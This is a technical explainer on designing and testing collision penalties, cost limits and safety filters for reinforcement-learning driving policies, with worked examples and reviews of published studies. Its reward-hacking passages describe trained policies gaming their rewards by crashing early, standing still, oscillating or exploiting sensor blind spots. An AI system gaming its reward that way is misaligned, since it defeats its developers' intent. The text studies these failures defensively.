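After about 300 runs without contact, the 95% upper bound on the contact rate is about 1% per run. A car with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all the runs without contact. Dividing 3 by the number of contact-free runs approximates this bound, so a bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 such runs.

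The runs have to be independent and resemble the driving the developer cares about. Three hundred runs might consist of 30 repeats in each of 10 room layouts. If the layout almost entirely determines whether the car crashes, the test has only 10 independent results, and the upper bound is about 26%. The developer also can't restart the count after a crash and report only the clean runs that followed. One contact in 300 runs gives an upper bound of about 1.6%.

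The bound also depends on which sensor recorded zero contacts. If the developer uses the proxy instead of bump sensors, the bound rises to about 1.1% when the proxy catches 90% of contacts and to about 3% when it catches only a third.

By the same calculation, a small sample of video can't rule out a large number of missed contacts. If reviewers watch 10 randomly chosen alarm-free hours and find no contact, the upper bound is still 3 missed contacts in 10 hours, or 60 in 200 hours. That is three times the number of contacts in the earlier example. Bump sensors that run for the whole test therefore measure sensitivity much better than occasional video checks.

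### Why a new policy needs a new test

A proxy's sensitivity depends on the mix of contacts that occur, and training the policy against the proxy changes that mix. The policy gets a penalty for the contacts the proxy detects, so it learns to avoid those first. A growing share of its remaining contacts will be ones the proxy misses.

In the earlier example, the proxy detected all 17 of the old policy's front and side contacts but only 1 of its 3 rear contacts. Suppose the new policy avoids obstacles ahead by reversing more often, and in another 200 hours it has 1 frontal contact and 6 rear contacts. The proxy's detection rates are unchanged, so it detects the frontal contact and 2 of the rear ones.

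| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Real contacts | 20 | 7 |
| Contacts caught by the proxy | 18 | 3 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 43% |

The new policy is safer, but the proxy overstates the improvement. Contacts the proxy detects fall by 83%, while real contacts fall by 65%. A policy can also learn to exploit the proxy's errors, which would widen the gap between these two reductions.

Precision can change as well. If the new policy stays just outside the 8 cm threshold, most of the 600 false alarms may disappear, which would raise the proxy's precision without making it better at detecting contacts.

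After training, the developer should therefore put the bump sensors back on and repeat the test, keeping their readings out of the reward. Some of the old staged tests are still useful because they show how the proxy responds to a given obstacle, direction and speed. But only driving with the new policy can show which contacts occur and how often. If training continues on the car, a short reference test after each major update is safer than one long test at the beginning.

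## Turning the proxy into a penalty or a constraint

Once a developer knows how often the proxy is right, they decide how many points to subtract at each clearance. The points add up over an episode, so a tiny penalty on each step can total more than the penalty for a crash.

### Five penalties at the same clearances

Let d be the clearance in metres. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a driving policy on recorded San Francisco traffic with a linear penalty:

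reward = min(d − 1, 0)

This penalty is zero when the nearest vehicle is at least 1 metre away, and falls steadily to −1 at contact. The distance d was measured between simulated vehicles' bounding boxes, but the formula works with any estimate of clearance.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Transfer Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, used lidar readings instead. Three small radio-controlled cars each trained their own network, and a server regularly averaged the networks. The reward at each step was

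reward = 8 − 60 × [min(r) < 1.1] − 2^(7 − m)

The square bracket is 1 if the shortest reading is below 1.1 and 0 otherwise, and m is the average of the lowest readings. The cars first multiplied their readings by 6.67 to match the scale of the simulator. If the lidar reported metres, the threshold was therefore about 16.5 cm, and the exponential penalty halved with every 15 cm added to the average. The penalty cancelled the 8 points when the average was 60 cm, so a car earned a positive reward only when the average was higher than that. At an average of 16.5 cm the penalty was about 60, and it doubled if the shortest reading fell below the threshold.

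The table compares five penalty shapes, scaled to reach −1 at contact. The step penalty applies below 25 cm. The banded penalty subtracts 0.5 below 50 cm and 1 below 25 cm, so it doubles when the distance halves, as Niu and colleagues' penalty did. The exponential column treats ranges as clearances and leaves out Liang and colleagues' other terms. The last two columns use min(t/0.55 − 1, 0), where t is the time to collision in seconds and 0.55 seconds is the braking threshold calculated earlier for the example car. They assume the car is driving straight at a wall.

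| Clearance | Step | Banded | Linear | Exponential | Time to collision, 2.4 m/s | Time to collision, 0.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 0.80 m | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.02 | −0.39 | 0 |
| 0.40 m | 0 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.16 | −0.70 | 0 |
| 0.20 m | −1 | −1 | −0.80 | −0.40 | −0.85 | −0.39 |
| 0.05 m | −1 | −1 | −0.95 | −0.79 | −0.96 | −0.85 |

The linear and time-to-collision penalties encourage the policy to turn or slow down while the car is still at a distance from an obstacle. The step penalty starts at 25 cm, which is too close for a car travelling at 2.4 metres per second to stop. The algorithm can still learn to turn earlier with this penalty, but only by trial and error.

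The step and banded penalties are flat near contact, so a car 5 cm from a wall doesn't reduce them by moving out to 20 cm. The exponential penalty is steepest in this range. Moving from 20 cm to 5 cm raises it by 0.40, compared with 0.15 for the linear penalty.

In a corridor 70 cm wide, the 30 cm wide example car is never more than 20 cm from the nearer wall. The step and banded penalties deduct 1 point per time step wherever it drives, so the policy may learn to avoid the corridor altogether. The linear and exponential penalties are smallest in the middle, so the policy can learn to stay centred, although it loses points even when it drives perfectly. The time-to-collision penalty is zero if the car drives parallel to the walls and the calculation counts only measured points in its path.

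The four distance-based penalties also reward speed, because driving through the corridor twice as fast halves the number of steps and therefore the total penalty. A penalty meant to make the car more careful may instead make it rush through tight spaces.

Lu and colleagues found that their sloping penalties led to fewer collisions and fewer road departures than a simple −1 for either event. This is good evidence for giving some warning before contact, but they didn't include a step penalty that starts at a distance in the comparison. Liang and colleagues used the same reward in every version of their system, so their experiment doesn't show which penalty works better either.

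### When crashing early scores better than finishing

Suppose a car needs 20 seconds to get through a narrow passage. The policy acts 10 times a second, and each step near the walls costs 0.1 points, so driving through costs 20. A crash costs 10 and ends the episode, and reaching the goal earns 5. Ignoring discounting, the totals are

finishing: 5 − 20 = −15

crashing at the entrance: −10

The crash scores better, as does any crash in the first five seconds. If the car can't avoid the passage, the policy with the highest total reward drives it into the wall as soon as possible.

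Discounting can hide the problem. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, finishing scores about −8 and the crash still scores −10. If each step counts only 0.1% less, finishing scores about −14, which is again worse than crashing.

The obvious repairs interact, as the table shows for a car that can also wait outside the passage until a 60-second time limit.

| Change to the reward | Finish | Crash at the entrance | Wait outside |
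|---|---|---|---|
| None | −15 | −10 | 0 |
| A crash costs 30 | −15 | −30 | 0 |
| Waiting costs 0.1 a step | −15 | −10 | −60 |
| A crash costs 30 and waiting costs 0.1 a step | −15 | −30 | −60 |
| The goal earns 25 | +5 | −10 | 0 |

If the developer only raises the crash penalty, the car scores highest by never entering, and if the developer only adds a waiting penalty, it scores highest by crashing. It scores highest by finishing if the developer makes both changes, or if the reward for reaching the goal exceeds the 20 points lost on the way.

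Even then, the reward for speed remains. With a goal reward of 25, finishing in 10 seconds instead of 20 scores 15 instead of 5. A policy that drove at the higher speed would score higher on average even if it crashed at the entrance in up to 40% of its attempts. The developer can remove this incentive by penalising each metre driven near a wall rather than each step. But a car parked beside the wall then receives no penalty, so the reward must include some other incentive to keep moving.

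A larger crash penalty is also an unreliable way to create a safety margin. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target past two pillars. With only a collision penalty, the arm passed about 10 mm from the nearest pillar. A penalty 25 times larger left the average clearance at 10 mm, and one 50 times larger raised it to 17 mm. The size of the penalty doesn't affect the score of a path that misses the pillar, so the shortest path still runs close to the surface.

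In preliminary runs without a proximity penalty, Hao ended each episode at the first collision, and the policy ended up colliding every time. Hao treats this as a failure to learn, and the reward may explain it. At every step, the reward subtracted the distance to the target in metres plus 0.05, so an arm 30 cm away lost 0.35. The collision penalty in the main experiments was 0.2. If the preliminary runs used the same value, an arm that hadn't yet learned to reach the target lost less by crashing than by continuing to search.

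Hao solved this by letting the episode continue after a collision. In the passage example, a car that crashed and still had to drive through would score −25, so it could no longer avoid the drive through the passage by crashing. On a real car, this works only if the car can back away and continue driving.

*Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* tested a similar change for simulated lidar robots. The simulator restarted the episode at the second collision instead of the first, so the robot got another try at the obstacle it had just hit. During testing, any collision still counted as a failure. In a map the robot hadn't trained on, its success rate rose from 74% to 80%. It also needed at least 36.7% fewer training steps to reach success rates of 50%, 70% and 80%. Allowing 50 collisions gave worse results than restarting at the first, probably because the training data filled with near-identical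 failures.

This method wouldn't fix the early-crash problem because, although the simulation continues after a collision, the algorithm calculates future reward as if the episode had ended there. In the passage example, the crash would still score −10. The problem didn't arise in the study because the reward had no penalty for being near a wall. The study's gain presumably came from giving the robot more practice in difficult places.

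### A vehicle that stops

A proximity penalty encourages a policy to stand still in open space. Lu and colleagues' policy covered only 71% to 78% of the human driver's distance when it learned from the safety penalties alone. In one example, it slowed down in a junction and the car behind hit it. The other cars were replaying recordings and couldn't brake in response, so a real driver might have avoided that crash.

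A small reward for progress made the policy drive further with little loss of safety, but a large one caused more failures. Lu and colleagues' main remedy was to reward the policy for choosing the same commands as the human driver. In the hardest 1% of situations, the policy trained with both this reward and safety penalties failed 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the penalties alone and 5.8% for simple imitation. Across all situations, it covered 88% of the human's distance, versus 71% for the penalties alone. People seldom stop for no reason, so their driving is a useful guide, but the method needs a large log of it.

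*CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026) penalised stopping directly. The simulated car earned no progress reward below 0.2 metres per second. A penalty began once the car had stayed below 0.6 metres per second for more than a set time, which ranged from 1.25 to 1.75 seconds depending on the stage of training, and grew to its full size over the next four seconds. In the later stages, the episode also ended if the car remained stuck. The penalty didn't apply at red lights, where it would have encouraged the car to drive through.

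On the longest routes, this system reached the goal in all 20 recorded drives, while two comparison systems did so in 5% and 10% of theirs. Collision rates need to be read with completion rates, because a system can avoid collisions and still fail to reach the goal. On the shortest routes, one comparison system collided in only 4 of 20 drives, but it got stuck in 8 and ran out of time in 6.

These results don't show how much the stopping penalty contributed, because the systems also differed in their sensors and the rest of their rewards, and each was trained only once. The roads had no other traffic, and removing the lidar input made no measurable difference, so the experiment provides little evidence about avoiding obstacles.

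### Penalising the approach instead of the position

A car has to be close to something when it parks, so a penalty at every step would punish good parking. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, avoided this in a camera-based parking system by penalising only movement towards an obstacle. They gave each clearance a value,

V(d) = √min(d, 1)

and set the reward for each action to the lowest value reached during it minus the value at the start. Approaching steadily from 1 metre to 25 cm costs 0.5 in total, and staying at 25 cm costs nothing. The square root is steepest near zero, so the last 4 cm before contact cost as much as the first 36 cm inside the 1-metre limit.

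One of the test spaces left only about 10 cm on each side of the car. Under this rule, a car entering it from open space loses 0.68 points in total, whereas Lu and colleagues' linear penalty would subtract 0.9 at every step inside. If the narrow passage in the early-crash example left 25 cm on each side, the rule would give 4.5 for finishing, −11 for crashing and 0 for waiting outside, so finishing would score highest without any other change. But the rule gives no points back for moving away, so a car that repeatedly swings towards a wall and away again loses points on every approach.

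A second penalty in REAP depended on how much of the car's predicted path over the next half-second was blocked by an obstacle. A path that was 80% blocked received a larger penalty than one that was 20% blocked.

In 200 simulated attempts, the full system parked successfully 83.5% of the time and collided 11.5% of the time. Without the approach penalty, success fell to 73.5% and collisions rose to 16.5%. The ten extra collisions could be chance, but the drop in successful parking is less likely to be. The policy also parked a real car, with mixed results.

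If moving away earned back exactly what the approach had cost, the penalty would be an example of potential-based shaping. This adds the following term to the reward at each step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before the step, s′ is the situation after it, Φ is any score for a situation, such as clearance, and γ is the discount factor. Hao cites a proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that adding F does not change the best policy.

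This is because the shaping terms cancel. Suppose Φ is clearance in metres and there is no discounting. A car that goes from 1 metre to 5 cm and back gets −0.95 and then +0.95. A car that goes from 1 metre to 50 cm and back gets −0.5 and then +0.5. The total is zero in both cases. Shaping can help the algorithm learn sooner which way to turn, but it can't make the best policy keep a wider margin than the original reward favoured.

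In tasks that end, the proof holds only if Φ has the same value at every ending, usually zero. If Φ still equals clearance at the end, finishing in open space earns more reward than finishing beside a wall, which may change the best policy.

A developer who wants a margin has to change the best policy, and Hao did so deliberately. Within 8 cm of a pillar, the reward subtracted

1.5 × ((0.08 − d) / 0.08)²

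at each step. The arm's average clearance rose from 10 mm to 48 mm. This mattered when Hao increased the pillars' radius from 3 cm to 5.5 cm without telling the policy. With the penalty, the arm reached the target without a collision in 89% of attempts, compared with 10% when the reward had no such term.

Keeping this margin made the path about 19% longer, and the arm missed more of the furthest targets. When Hao doubled the weight of the penalty, 3 of 10 training runs never learned to reach the target. The 48 mm margin was well short of the 8 cm at which the penalty began, because the arm also lost points for long detours. So a developer can't assume that a penalty starting at 50 cm will produce a 50 cm margin, and should measure the margin that the trained policy keeps.

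Most of this evidence comes from simulators that knew exactly where the obstacles were:

| Source | Safety signal in training | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Simulated distance between boxes | Simulated cars among recorded traffic |
| Liang and colleagues | Simulated and real lidar readings | Three small real cars |
| Hao | Exact simulated pillar positions | A simulated robot arm |
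| Li and colleagues (REAP) | Simulated collision checks and obstacle maps | Simulated and real cars |
| *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* | Simulator collision labels | Simulated robots, with a few runs on three real ones |
| Saleem and Kim | CARLA collision labels | Simulated cars without traffic |

Only Liang and colleagues trained with a proxy from a real lidar, and they were comparing ways of sharing what the cars had learned. None of these experiments shows which penalty works best when the measured clearance is wrong.

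### A limit on the expected safety cost

A developer can measure safety with a cost that is separate from the reward, such as the number of steps with less than 10 cm of clearance, and set a limit L on it instead of choosing a penalty weight. The algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected cost per episode is no more than L.

One common method subtracts w × cost from the reward and adjusts the weight w during training:

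new w = max(0, w + k × (average cost − L))

where k sets the speed of adjustment. If L is 5 steps, the average is 25 and k is 0.01, w rises by 0.2. Once the average falls below 5, w starts to fall again. The developer doesn't have to guess how many points a close pass should cost, only how many steps of close driving are acceptable.

The limit applies to the average, so nine clean episodes and one with 50 steps of scraping along a wall would satisfy a limit of 5. Hao also notes that the cost typically records only collisions, in which case the limit doesn't require any clearance, and the developer has to build a margin into the cost.

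A limit can also lead the policy to crash early again. Driving through the narrow passage takes 200 steps, all close to a wall. If each step adds 1 to the cost and the limit is 50, a policy that drives through every time exceeds the limit, so the weight w keeps rising. When w reaches 0.1, the penalty is the same as in the worked example. Above that, crashing looks even better because it stops the cost from growing. A crash therefore needs its own cost, larger than the cost of driving the rest of the way.

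The proxy's errors also carry over to the penalty or constraint. If most alarms are false, as they were in the 200-hour example, a limit on alarms mainly restricts harmless close passes.

### A safety filter

A safety filter acts while the car drives, unlike a penalty or a cost limit, and replaces any command that breaks its rule. The rule could use the earlier emergency-brake formula to cap the speed so that the car can always stop within the clearance ahead. With a delay of 0.25 seconds and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the example car may travel at up to 1.05 metres per second when an obstacle is 40 cm ahead. If the policy outputs a speed of 2.4 metres per second, the filter reduces it to 1.05.

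Some filters also correct the steering, and others hand control to a separately trained recovery policy. Hao points out that all of them need information about the obstacle when they act. A filter that uses the same lidar as the policy therefore has the same blind spots. The safety guarantee also holds only under the filter's assumptions, such as that obstacles stand still.

If the filter runs during training, the policy may learn to rely on it. Suppose the policy commands full speed towards a wall and the filter slows the car safely. Good progress and no crash follow the full-speed command, so training makes that command more likely. Srouji and colleagues penalize each activation of the emergency brake, which discourages such commands. The developer can also run the trained policy in a simulator with the filter switched off and count the crashes.

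A filter can also leave a car stuck. If it stops the car with its bumper against a wall, it will block every forward command, so the policy needs to have learned to reverse. But of these methods, only a filter can stop a bad command before the car carries it out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that REAP's penalties don't formally guarantee safety, and recommend adding a filter or a fallback planner for wider use.

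### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a high reward by doing something the developer didn't want. The early crash is one example. The algorithm strengthens whatever scores well, so this can happen without any intention to cheat. Lu and colleagues call the design of driving rewards an open challenge, citing *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* by Knox and others.

Li and colleagues warn that rewarding a parking car whenever it gets closer to the space or lines up better with it can lead the car to keep switching between forward and reverse to collect points. They instead gave a bonus for reaching a position from which a conventional planner could finish parking. The car could earn this bonus only once per episode, so it gained nothing by repeating the manoeuvre.

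Under Saleem and Kim's published constants, a car could gain reward by standing still if no other rule prevented it. In the final stage of training, a car stopped on a straight road, centred on its route and facing the right way, earns 1 point per step for following the route and loses at most 0.75 for stopping. Over the maximum episode of 250 seconds, it would collect about 1,300 points, the same as the bonus for completing a 125-metre route. Saleem and Kim prevent this by ending the episode after the car has been stuck for 6.5 seconds, and their trained policy did complete its routes. But a developer who copied the reward without that rule might end up with a policy that keeps the car parked.

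A policy can exploit a range-based penalty wherever the sensor is blind. A RoboRacer policy, for example, could lower its penalty by backing towards a wall outside its sensor's field of view, or by pressing against an obstacle if the sensor returns infinity for anything closer than its minimum range.

Before training, the developer can catch many of these problems by writing down a few simple drives and calculating the total reward for each. These should include finishing slowly, finishing fast, crashing at once, standing still, and moving back and forth. If a worse drive gets a higher total than a better one, the reward needs changing. This check takes minutes and would have exposed the early crash.

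It won't reveal a trick that the developer hasn't thought of, so someone also has to watch the trained policy drive and score it on something other than its reward. Reaching the target would have been a poor score for Hao's simulated arm, because the arm could pass straight through the pillars. Policies that collided in 80% of episodes still reached the target almost every time, so Hao counted only the attempts that reached it without a collision.

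## What happens to the safety term when the policy moves to hardware

Developers usually apply the penalty or cost limit only while training the policy in the simulator, not after copying it onto a car. The policy will still avoid collisions as it learned to if the lidar reports distances as the simulated sensor did and the car responds to commands as the simulated car did. If the developer uses a proxy to measure safety on the car, the results also depend on whether the proxy counts the same events as the simulator's collision label.

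### How a 10 cm margin becomes a contact

Suppose the example car approaches a wall at 2.4 metres per second. In the simulator, the policy brakes when the clearance is 0.82 m. At a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 0.72 m to stop, so it stops 10 cm from the wall.

The real wall has a dark panel that the lidar doesn't detect until the car is 0.60 m away. The policy brakes as soon as the panel appears in the scan, but the car no longer has enough room to stop and hits the wall at about 1 m/s.

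Now suppose the lidar measures the wall correctly, but the real brakes act 0.1 seconds later than the simulated ones. During that time the car travels

2.4 × 0.1 = 0.24 m

This leaves 0.58 m, and the car hits the wall at about 1.1 m/s. A delay of just over 0.04 s would have used up the 10 cm margin.

The proxy can miss collisions even if the lidar and the brakes work perfectly. The simulator's label includes contacts behind a RoboRacer, but the car's scan doesn't cover that area. If the policy continues training on the car with a penalty based on the scan, it receives no penalty for reversing towards a chair leg. The clearance it used to keep behind the car can shrink until the car touches the leg, while the recorded collision rate stays at zero.

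A developer can't tell from the real car's collision count whether the problem is an inaccurate lidar model, slow brakes or unrecorded contacts. A better lidar model won't help with slow brakes, and neither improvement will reveal contacts that nobody recorded.

### The F1/10 corridor experiments of 2019

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car*, studied the effects of lidar errors. They used an F1/10 car, an early version of the RoboRacer, in a corridor with right-angle turns. A neural network steered it from lidar readings alone, at a fixed throttle that gave a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second. The training reward was 10 points for each step without a crash, with a small penalty for sharp steering on the straights and a 100-point penalty for a crash.

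The researchers trained 12 such controllers, each using 21 of the lidar's 1,081 beams. Six learned with the DDPG algorithm and six with the later TD3. They then tried to prove that each controller was safe in the simulated corridor. For a 20 cm range of starting positions, their software calculated everywhere the car could go in seven seconds, long enough to get round one corner. A controller passed if the car could never come within 0.3 m of a wall.

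Seven of the 12 controllers passed. For the other five, the software crashed or ran out of time, so their safety remained unknown. The calculation was slow because the software had to divide the starting range into slices of 0.5 cm or less, and each slice took 1 to 2.5 hours. With 41 beams, it finished 98 of 100 slices for one controller. With 61 beams, it couldn't verify any.

The real corridor had the same dimensions as the simulated one, but it had reflective surfaces. When one of these deflected a beam, the scan showed no obstacle in that direction. The researchers covered most of the reflective surfaces and ran every controller ten times, then uncovered the surfaces and repeated the test. They counted a run as safe if the car didn't hit a wall.

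| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |
| The 7 that passed verification | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| The other 5 | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| The 6 trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| The 6 trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

About 91% of runs were safe with the surfaces covered, and 63% with them uncovered. Of two controllers that had passed verification, one completed none of its ten runs in the uncovered corridor and the other completed two. The verification was for a lidar that measured every wall correctly, but the real lidar mismeasured some of them.

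When the surfaces were covered, controllers without a proof did about as well as verified ones, with 90% of their runs safe compared with 91%. Ivanov and colleagues describe verification as strongly correlated with safe behaviour in these runs, but the runs are better evidence that the simulated lidar was accurate when nothing deflected the beams.

The difficulty of verifying a controller was a more useful warning of failure. The two verified controllers that failed in the uncovered corridor had needed slices of 0.2 cm, a sign that small changes in their readings could produce very different paths. The five verified with 0.5 cm slices each completed nine of their ten uncovered runs. However, all five were trained with TD3, so the algorithm may explain the difference instead.

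The experiment also didn't measure the margin on the real car. The proof was about staying 0.3 m from the walls, but a real run that passed 1 cm from a wall counted as safe. The equations treat the car as a point, so if the 0.3 m is measured from that point, the body of a car 0.30 m wide takes up half of it.

To test whether missing beams explained the crashes, the researchers removed five of the 21 readings around the turn in the simulator, copying a pattern from a real scan that had led to a crash. Four controllers then stayed safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. In the real uncovered corridor, the same four had completed 0, 4, 9 and 9 of their ten runs. A developer could have used this simulation to reject the worst controllers before testing them on hardware.

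The researchers could not train a controller that coped reliably with these faults. One likely reason is that each network received only one scan at a time, and in a single scan a missing wall looks the same as an opening. Some later policies, including Clement and colleagues', receive several scans at once and could at least detect that a wall has suddenly vanished, although that experiment didn't test whether they do.

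### When the car responds differently

*Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* trained its policy with a crash penalty and a proximity penalty that rose steeply at about 0.5 m. The policy passed a rival in 88% of 300 simulated attempts and 87% of its attempts on a real track. These results suggest almost no gap between simulation and hardware, at least in passing rate.

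Network delays made the real car steer late, so the researchers cut its top speed from 2 to 1.5 metres per second. They also limited the rival to 0.75 metres per second, half the overtaking car's top speed, compared with three-quarters in simulation. This made passing easier, which may have made up for any performance the policy lost in the move to hardware.

The real track was also narrower, at 2 m instead of the 2.5 m used in the simulated test. If a rival 30 cm wide drives down the middle, a lidar passing through the centre of the gap is 0.55 m from the nearest surface on the wider track and about 0.43 m on the narrower one. A car could therefore pass with little penalty in the simulated test but not on the real track. This policy had trained on tracks as narrow as 1.5 m, but one trained only on wide tracks might have learned never to attempt the pass.

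Developers can make a simulated vehicle respond more like the real one by fitting the simulator to recordings of the real vehicle. Amano and Azumi (2026) did this in *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* for a WHILL Model CR, an electric vehicle about the size of a wheelchair. They recorded the commands and movements from several manoeuvres, replayed the commands in the simulator, and adjusted friction, control and weight settings until the simulated paths matched the real ones. On a figure-of-eight they hadn't used for the fitting, the typical position error fell from 0.85 m to 0.11 m.

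Most of the original error came from sideways slip, which matters for a safety margin because it determines how widely the vehicle swings in a turn. The remaining 11 cm error is larger than the example car's 10 cm margin. Unlike the replayed commands, a policy can correct some of this error as it drives. But the "real" positions came from counting wheel rotations, so the comparison could have missed some slip.

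Amano and Azumi then trained a camera-based policy in the fitted simulator and ran it on the real vehicle without further training. It avoided a cardboard box 2 m or 3 m ahead in every real run, though its path varied more from side to side than in simulation. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second, so it would travel at most 3 cm during a delay of 0.1 seconds. The test was also small, with one box at two distances, and the policy used neither lidar nor a proximity penalty.

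A policy can also learn a manoeuvre that only the simulator allows. Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small car to overtake in a simulator where the steering could jump from full left to full right in one step. Other researchers had found that policies that steer this way make real cars slalom, which takes more room than the simulated path did. The new reward therefore subtracted 2 points for each such reversal. As in the group's earlier racing policy, a collision carried no penalty beyond the loss of future reward.

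The researchers tested two versions of the policy on a 1:10-scale car at 1 metre per second, with another car approaching from the left, the right or straight ahead. One version had trained by overtaking cars going the same way, and the other by dodging cars racing towards it. Over ten trials from each direction, the first version avoided a collision in 18 of 30 trials, the second in 21 and a conventional planner in 14. The second version did better than the first mainly in head-on approaches, where it succeeded in 6 of 10 trials rather than 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

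Even the best version failed in 9 of 30 trials at walking pace. Its view, which covered only 45 degrees to each side, may have been part of the problem. Two cars approaching a crossroads at right angles and equal speed stay exactly 45 degrees from each other's direction of travel until they collide. If the other car is faster, it stays outside the view for most of the approach. The test didn't include a version without the steering penalty, so it doesn't show how much that penalty helped.

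### When the collision signal changes its meaning

In *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Lian and Zhang (2025) changed the source of the collision signal when they moved to hardware. Their robot uses a camera to search for an object, such as a book or a laptop. For the first million simulated episodes, it explored without a collision penalty while a second network learned from the simulator's labels to predict whether the next 25 cm step would hit something. During the next two million episodes, the policy received this prediction as an input and lost 0.5 points for each collision.

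In simulation, this training raised the share of searches that ended at the object without a collision from 53.5% to 60.5%. On a real TurtleBot4, the improvement was much larger:

| Version | Successful real searches without a collision |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 0 of 15 |
| Collision penalty from the start | 1 of 15 |
| Two stages of training, no collision prediction | 4 of 15 |
| Two stages of training with collision prediction | 12 of 15 |

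On the real robot, the researchers used lidar to sense collisions because the camera-based predictions might have been unreliable in real rooms. The version that succeeded 12 times therefore had sensor information that the policies without a collision input couldn't use. The result supports adding lidar to a camera-based robot, but it doesn't show that the original predictor worked on hardware. The policy had learned to respond to the probability of a collision during a 25 cm step, so the lidar signal had to represent roughly the same thing. A signal that rose when an obstacle was still 1 metre away would have made the robot turn much too early.

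In another of their simulated experiments, the predictor kept learning throughout training. The policy succeeded more than 80% of the time in the rooms it had trained in but only 60.2% of the time in new ones, compared with 60.0% for a policy without the predictor. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy had learned to rely on predictions that were almost perfect in familiar rooms but less accurate elsewhere. A policy that will use an imperfect collision proxy on the car should therefore train with an imperfect one too.

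Even a real collision label can mislead if the episodes change. Before moving their policies to a van, Huang and colleagues replaced CARLA's perfect overhead map with a rougher one made from a simulated camera image. They also replaced direct control of the pedals and steering with target speeds and curves. They tried this on three policies, ChatScene-SAC, VLM-RL and DriveVLM-RL, which differed only in their rewards. The table compares simulation results at the end of training before and after both changes.

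| Policy | Collision rate | Distance per episode | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-SAC | 0.85 → 0.33 | 320 m → 72 m | 11.3 → 25.7 |
| VLM-RL | 0.46 → 0.40 | 237 m → 101 m | 8.9 → 17.6 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 0.27 → 0.30 | 236 m → 86 m | 9.7 → 22.4 |

ChatScene-SAC's collision rate fell by more than half, but its episodes became much shorter and its collisions per kilometre more than doubled. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the apparent safety gain to shorter, more cautious drives. Dividing the average collision rate by the average distance gives lower figures than theirs, but these also rise, from 2.7 to 4.6 per kilometre.

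Other failures can hide collisions too. In 30 simulated test drives with the new inputs and controls, VLM-RL collided in 8 and ran a red light in 16. If a drive ends when the car runs a red light, it can't record a collision further on. A lower collision rate is therefore convincing only when reported with the distance driven and the other reasons drives ended.

The road tests used yet another measure and included only two of the policies, DriveVLM-RL and VLM-RL. Each policy attempted three short tasks, 20 times each, and the researchers recorded a safety violation whenever the safety driver intervened to prevent a collision or a traffic offence. DriveVLM-RL completed 18 attempts at following a car, 16 at passing a stationary obstacle and 15 at handling a stop sign, compared with 14, 5 and 2 for VLM-RL. At the stop sign, the driver intervened 4 times with DriveVLM-RL and 16 times with VLM-RL.

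DriveVLM-RL had succeeded in only 27% of the simulated test drives. The road results don't mean that it drives better on a real van, because the road tasks were much simpler and a safety layer limited the speed to 15 kilometres per hour. The policy also steered by a single camera, although the van carried three lidars. The road tests do show a large difference between two policies under the same conditions on one day, which is useful for choosing between them.

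### Training on faults and varied cars

Domain randomization means training across varied simulator settings so that the policy tolerates conditions it wasn't trained on. Its value depends on what the developer varies. Samak, Samak and Krovi (2024), in *Mixed-Reality Digital Twins*, trained racing policies with small random errors in the speed reading, lidar scan, throttle and steering. They also varied the tyre stiffness and suspension, and moved the car's centre of mass by up to 5 cm. Before scaling, the lidar noise had a standard deviation of no more than about 1 mm. Training with this noise may help a policy tolerate ordinary measurement error, but it doesn't prepare the policy for a wall that disappears from the scan.

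For that, the developer needs faults recorded from the real lidar. Missing beams tend to occur in groups, as they did around the corner in Ivanov and colleagues' study, and a group may last for many scans while the car approaches the same surface. Deleting the same number of beams at random would be a much easier test, because neighbouring beams would still show the wall.

In simulation, the sensor faults should be added to the scan that the policy receives. The penalty should still be computed from the true clearance, so that it accounts for obstacles the faulty scan misses. The policy may then slow down at every gap in the scan, including those caused by real openings, if nothing else in its inputs distinguishes them from faults.

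Varying the delay in simulation can produce a policy that meets its contact limit on average but fails consistently on a real car. Suppose the simulated delay varies evenly between 0 and 0.2 seconds. At 2.4 metres per second, the car travels up to 48 cm before it responds. If the developer allows contact in one of every ten approaches on average, the policy can meet that limit by leaving an extra 43 cm. But the real car has one particular delay. If it is 0.19 seconds, the car travels 46 cm before responding and hits the wall every time.

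### Cautious limits, wider margins and lower speeds

A more cautious cost limit would apply to each simulated car separately, including the worst one. In the delay example, the policy would have to leave 48 cm instead of 43 cm, a small increase that avoids a crash on every approach. But the worst simulated car has to be realistic. If the developer includes a 0.5-second delay that the real car never has, the policy needs an extra 1.2 m and might not enter an ordinary corridor.

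It is therefore worth measuring the delay before choosing the range. On Huang and colleagues' van, processing an image and calculating a command took 27 milliseconds, during which the van travels 11 cm at 15 kilometres per hour. The full delay also includes the time for the camera to capture the image and for the command to reach the vehicle's controls. A developer can measure the whole delay by suddenly placing a board in front of a slowly moving car and filming the board and the wheels together.

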